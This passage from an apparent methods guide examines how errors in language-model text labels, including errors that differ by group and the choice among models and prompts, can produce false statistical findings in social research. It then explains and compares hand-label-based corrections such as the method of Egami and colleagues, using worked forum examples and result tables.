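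Some of the "wrong" conclusions come from very small differences. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the machine-made labels give 0.051, the researchers count a missed effect, though the evidence is practically the same. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold. When the human labels gave a p-value just above it, the machine-made labels produced a false finding almost 70% of the time. Slight random noise would push only about half of such results below 0.05, so larger or more systematic errors were probably involved too. Errors also remained common far from the threshold, and the researchers report that allowing for uncertainty in the human results changed their estimates little.

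Another comparison gives better evidence of systematic errors. The team randomly changed some of the human labels until the set was as inaccurate as a model's labels. For several models and tasks, the random errors led to fewer wrong conclusions than the model's own errors did. One would expect this if the models' errors depended on the group, as in forum B.

A model that scored well on individual texts could therefore still lead to a wrong conclusion. In one task, a model had an F1 score of 93%, which reflects both the texts it missed and those it wrongly flagged, but the risk of a wrong conclusion was 50%. High agreement between human annotators did not predict a low risk either. The risk depended more on the task, ranging from 5% for recognising humour to over 65% for some models on ideology and similar categories.

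The models include GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which are well behind the leading systems of 2026. Newer models probably make fewer labelling errors, but the study gives little reason to expect the risk to disappear. Increasing Llama from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk by only five points.

### The choice of model and instructions

A researcher who wants a particular result can try several models and instructions and report only the combination that produces it. Baumann and colleagues found that at least one of their combinations produced a false finding for 94.4% of the hypotheses without a significant difference. Of the hypotheses with a significant difference, at least one combination hid the effect for 98.1%, and at least one reversed it for 68.3%.

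These percentages depend heavily on the number of attempts. Eighteen models with five sets of instructions make 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests with the usual 5% error rate would give at least one false finding 99% of the time. The attempts in the study were not independent, since they all used the same texts, but the comparison shows how easily at least one of many attempts can give a false finding. With only the seven best models, false findings were still possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses. A researcher can guard against the suspicion of having picked a favorable combination by choosing the model and instructions before seeing any results, or by reporting the results of every combination tried.

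The team's statistical model tried to predict which analyses would reach a wrong conclusion, but it explained only 15.4% of the variance. Whether a significant difference was present accounted for over half of that explained variance, the task for about a fifth, and the F1 score for 7.7%. Perhaps surprisingly, the choice of instructions accounted for less than 1%. The model considered whether the instructions included examples and how detailed they were.

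This finding gives reason to expect little protection against errors from adding detail or examples to instructions, but it doesn't show that wording has no effect. Better instructions reduce errors mainly by raising the F1 score, and the statistical model attributes that improvement to the score rather than to the instructions, as Baumann and colleagues partly acknowledge. The model also measures only whether one type of instruction is better on average, so it can miss cases where two equally detailed versions lead to opposite conclusions about the same hypothesis.

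### Models that err in opposite directions

Changing the model can shift the results even more visibly when a study reports how common something is. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three 7-billion-parameter language models label tweets for six tasks. The table shows their results for hate speech with plain instructions on 500 tweets. Human labelers had marked 43% of these tweets as hateful.

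| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets marked hateful | Reported share of hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% |

A researcher who switched from Zephyr to Mistral halfway through a project would report that hate speech had risen from 43% to 75% of tweets, even if the true share had not changed. When the instructions described the model as a labelling function instead of an assistant, Zephyr labelled 36.6% of the tweets as hate speech, which was too low, and Mistral labelled 67.8% of the same tweets as hate speech, which was too high.

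Zephyr's estimate with plain instructions is exactly right, but only because its two kinds of error cancel out at this share. With the same error rates, it would estimate 28% for a collection with 10% hate speech and 55% for one with 70%, reducing a real difference of 60 points to 27. Checking only the overall share on a test set would not have revealed this problem.

All three models underestimated the share of abortion tweets that opposed abortion, because they labelled many of the opposing tweets as taking no side. The share was 67.5% according to the human labels, but 27.9% according to Zephyr's and 43.9% according to those of each of the other two models. Prompting Mistral to reason before answering raised its estimate to 53.9%, while instructions that stressed safety and fairness lowered it to 37.1%. No prompt wording helped consistently across models and tasks.

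Kotte suggests that the models learned during training to avoid answers that people might find objectionable. This is plausible for Zephyr, which missed 73% of the offensive tweets in another task. However, the models also differ in design and training data, so the experiment can't identify the cause. It covers only small models and 280 tweets on one political topic.

### Correcting the labels with a random sample

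Researchers can correct for such errors without knowing their cause. The method that Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose needs only hand labels for a random sample of the texts. In its simplest form, it replaces each machine-made label *M* with

*M* + (*R*/*p*)(*Y* − *M*),

where *Y* is the human label, *R* is 1 for texts in the sample and 0 for the rest, and *p* is the probability that a text is in the sample.

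With probability *p*, a text is in the sample and its new value is *M* + (*Y* − *M*)/*p*. With probability 1 − *p* it is not, and its value stays at *M*. The average over all the samples that the researcher might have drawn is

*p*[*M* + (*Y* − *M*)/*p*] + (1 − *p*)*M* = *M* + (*Y* − *M*) = *Y*.

The corrected value is therefore right on average, no matter what errors the classifier makes or which group they affect. The researcher doesn't have to name the source of the error, as they would when erasing a confounder from embeddings.

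In the forum example, suppose the researcher hand-labels 100 random posts from each forum, so *p* is 0.1. In forum B, the sample will on average include 12 of the 120 posts that the classifier wrongly flagged and 4 of the 40 that it missed. Each wrongly flagged post gets the value 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9, and each missed post gets 0 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 10. These changes lower the total by 80 (12 × 10 − 4 × 10), from 280 hostile posts to the correct 200. In forum A, an average sample contains four errors of each kind, so the total stays at 200 and the false difference of 8 points between the forums disappears.

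Values such as −9 make no sense as labels for individual posts, so a moderator can't use the method to decide which posts to delete. It works for estimating shares and averages, and for regressions that use the label as the outcome.

The researcher must also know *p* for every text, and it can't be zero. *p* may differ between texts if the researcher records it. A sample of whichever posts were easiest to find doesn't meet these requirements. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) advise hand-labelling enough texts from each category and from each group that a study will compare. They also advise never using the hand-labelled texts as examples in the model's instructions, because the model would then seem more accurate than it is.

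Sampling by category can make the correction more precise. If the researcher hand-labels 50 flagged and 50 unflagged posts from each forum instead of 100 at random, the standard error of the corrected difference falls from about 4.9 points to 4.3. Checking more of the flagged posts helps because they contain a larger share of errors.

### The price in precision

A standard error of 4.9 points is still large. Hand-labelling all 2,000 posts would reduce it to 1.8 points. With 200 hand labels and the correction, a real difference of 8 points would be significant only a little over a third of the time. The uncorrected labels appear far more precise, which is why the false difference was significant.

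Using the 200 hand labels alone would give a standard error of 5.7 points, so the machine-made labels add only a little information. In forum A, they predict the human labels well enough to cut the sampling variance roughly in half. In forum B, where 16% of the machine-made labels are wrong and only 20% of the posts are hostile, they hardly help.

The full method of Egami and colleagues is meant to make better use of poor labels. The researchers train a program on the hand-labelled texts to predict *Y* from the machine-made label and other information, then replace *M* with this prediction. The proof above still holds as long as the program is trained on different texts from those it makes predictions for, so they divide the texts into parts and train a separate program for each.

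In a simulation, they found that labels with 90% accuracy could give 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They then tested the method on 18 real data sets. The table shows how the intervals performed in four of the real tasks, which involved estimating how common each category was, using about 500 texts and 100 hand labels. The last three columns give the typical error in percentage points.

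| Task | Accuracy of machine labels | Intervals correct, machine only | Intervals correct, corrected | Error, machine only | Error, hand only | Error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 0.6% | 96.2% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 67.2% | 94.0% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 0.0% | 94.8% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech | 35.9% | 17.4% | 94.1% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

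The correction made the intervals reliable in all four tasks, but so did using the hand labels alone. The correction improved usefully on hand labels alone for misinformation, but barely for toxicity and hate speech, where the language model was often wrong. For emotion, the uncorrected labels had the smallest typical error, but the researcher could not have known this without hand labels, and a third of the intervals from the uncorrected labels missed the true value.

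The largest gains came in a regression on 10,000 bills from the US Congress, which examined what kind of legislator proposes bills about the economy. The corrected estimates had a typical error 14% smaller than estimates from hand labels alone. The reduction rose to 31% when the language model that supplied the labels was given five examples first. Better labels therefore make the corrected results more precise, while bad labels produce false results only in the uncorrected analysis.

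### Twenty-one remedies compared

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using a limited number of hand labels. They chose the texts for hand-labelling at random, by the language model's stated confidence, or with a program that predicted which texts the model was likely to mislabel. They then used the hand labels alone, mixed them with machine-made labels, or combined the two using a statistical correction. The machine-made labels came from a random model, GPT-4o, or whichever model did best on the hand-labelled texts.

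Simply replacing some of the machine-made labels with human ones did little to prevent false findings, which still occurred for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses without a significant difference. If the researcher in the example replaced the labels of 100 posts from forum B, the reported share would fall only from 28% to about 27%, because 90% of the errors would remain.

Egami and colleagues' method greatly reduced false findings. A related method, confidence-driven inference, brought the rate of false findings down to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 hand labels. But the corrections raised the share of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. A hundred hand labels contain limited information, and the uncorrected mixture yields more real differences partly because it yields more differences of every kind, so most of that increase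 is not a flaw in the corrections.

Hand labels alone did surprisingly well. With 100 of them, the rate of false findings was about 10%, far below that of the uncorrected mixture. With 1,000, hand labels alone had an overall risk of about 20%, lower on average than any method that used a language model, and gave the fewest false findings for any given rate of missed effects.

The result for 100 labels is less impressive than it sounds, because small samples rarely show significant differences of any kind. A researcher who never reported a difference would have no false findings but would miss every real effect, for an overall risk of 50%. A real difference between 20% and 28% would be significant only about 15% of the time with 50 hand-labelled posts from each forum, and about 84% of the time with 500 from each.

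The test also favoured hand labels in two ways. They came from the human labels that defined the right answer, so by construction they contained no errors. In the smaller data sets, the hand-labelled texts could also make up as much as 70% of the texts behind the human result, which makes agreement with that result likely. A real project with 1,000 hand labels and a million unlabelled texts would have neither advantage.

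This may partly explain why Egami and colleagues found that the correction improved on hand labels while Baumann and colleagues found that it usually did not. The two teams also used different measures. Egami and colleagues looked at the size of the errors, and Baumann and colleagues looked at whether a result was significant. The simulations by TeBlunthuis and colleagues fit both findings. When errors in the outcome were related to a predictor, their correction needed a large data set overall to be much more precise than hand labels alone.

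TeBlunthuis et al. and Baumann et al. therefore both recommend starting with hand labels. If a random sample of a few hundred hand-labeled texts is enough to answer the question, the researcher doesn't need a classifier. If the result is too uncertain, the researcher can use the same sample to correct the machine-made labels.

These corrections cannot remove errors that the human annotators share with the classifier. Suppose the annotators also mistake some of the friendly insults in forum B for hostility and mark 5% of its 800 harmless posts as hostile. The corrected rates would then be 24% for forum B and 20% for forum A. Annotators made this kind of mistake with the tweets in African American English that Sap and colleagues studied. A researcher who compares groups may therefore gain more from annotators who know how each group talks than from more labels.
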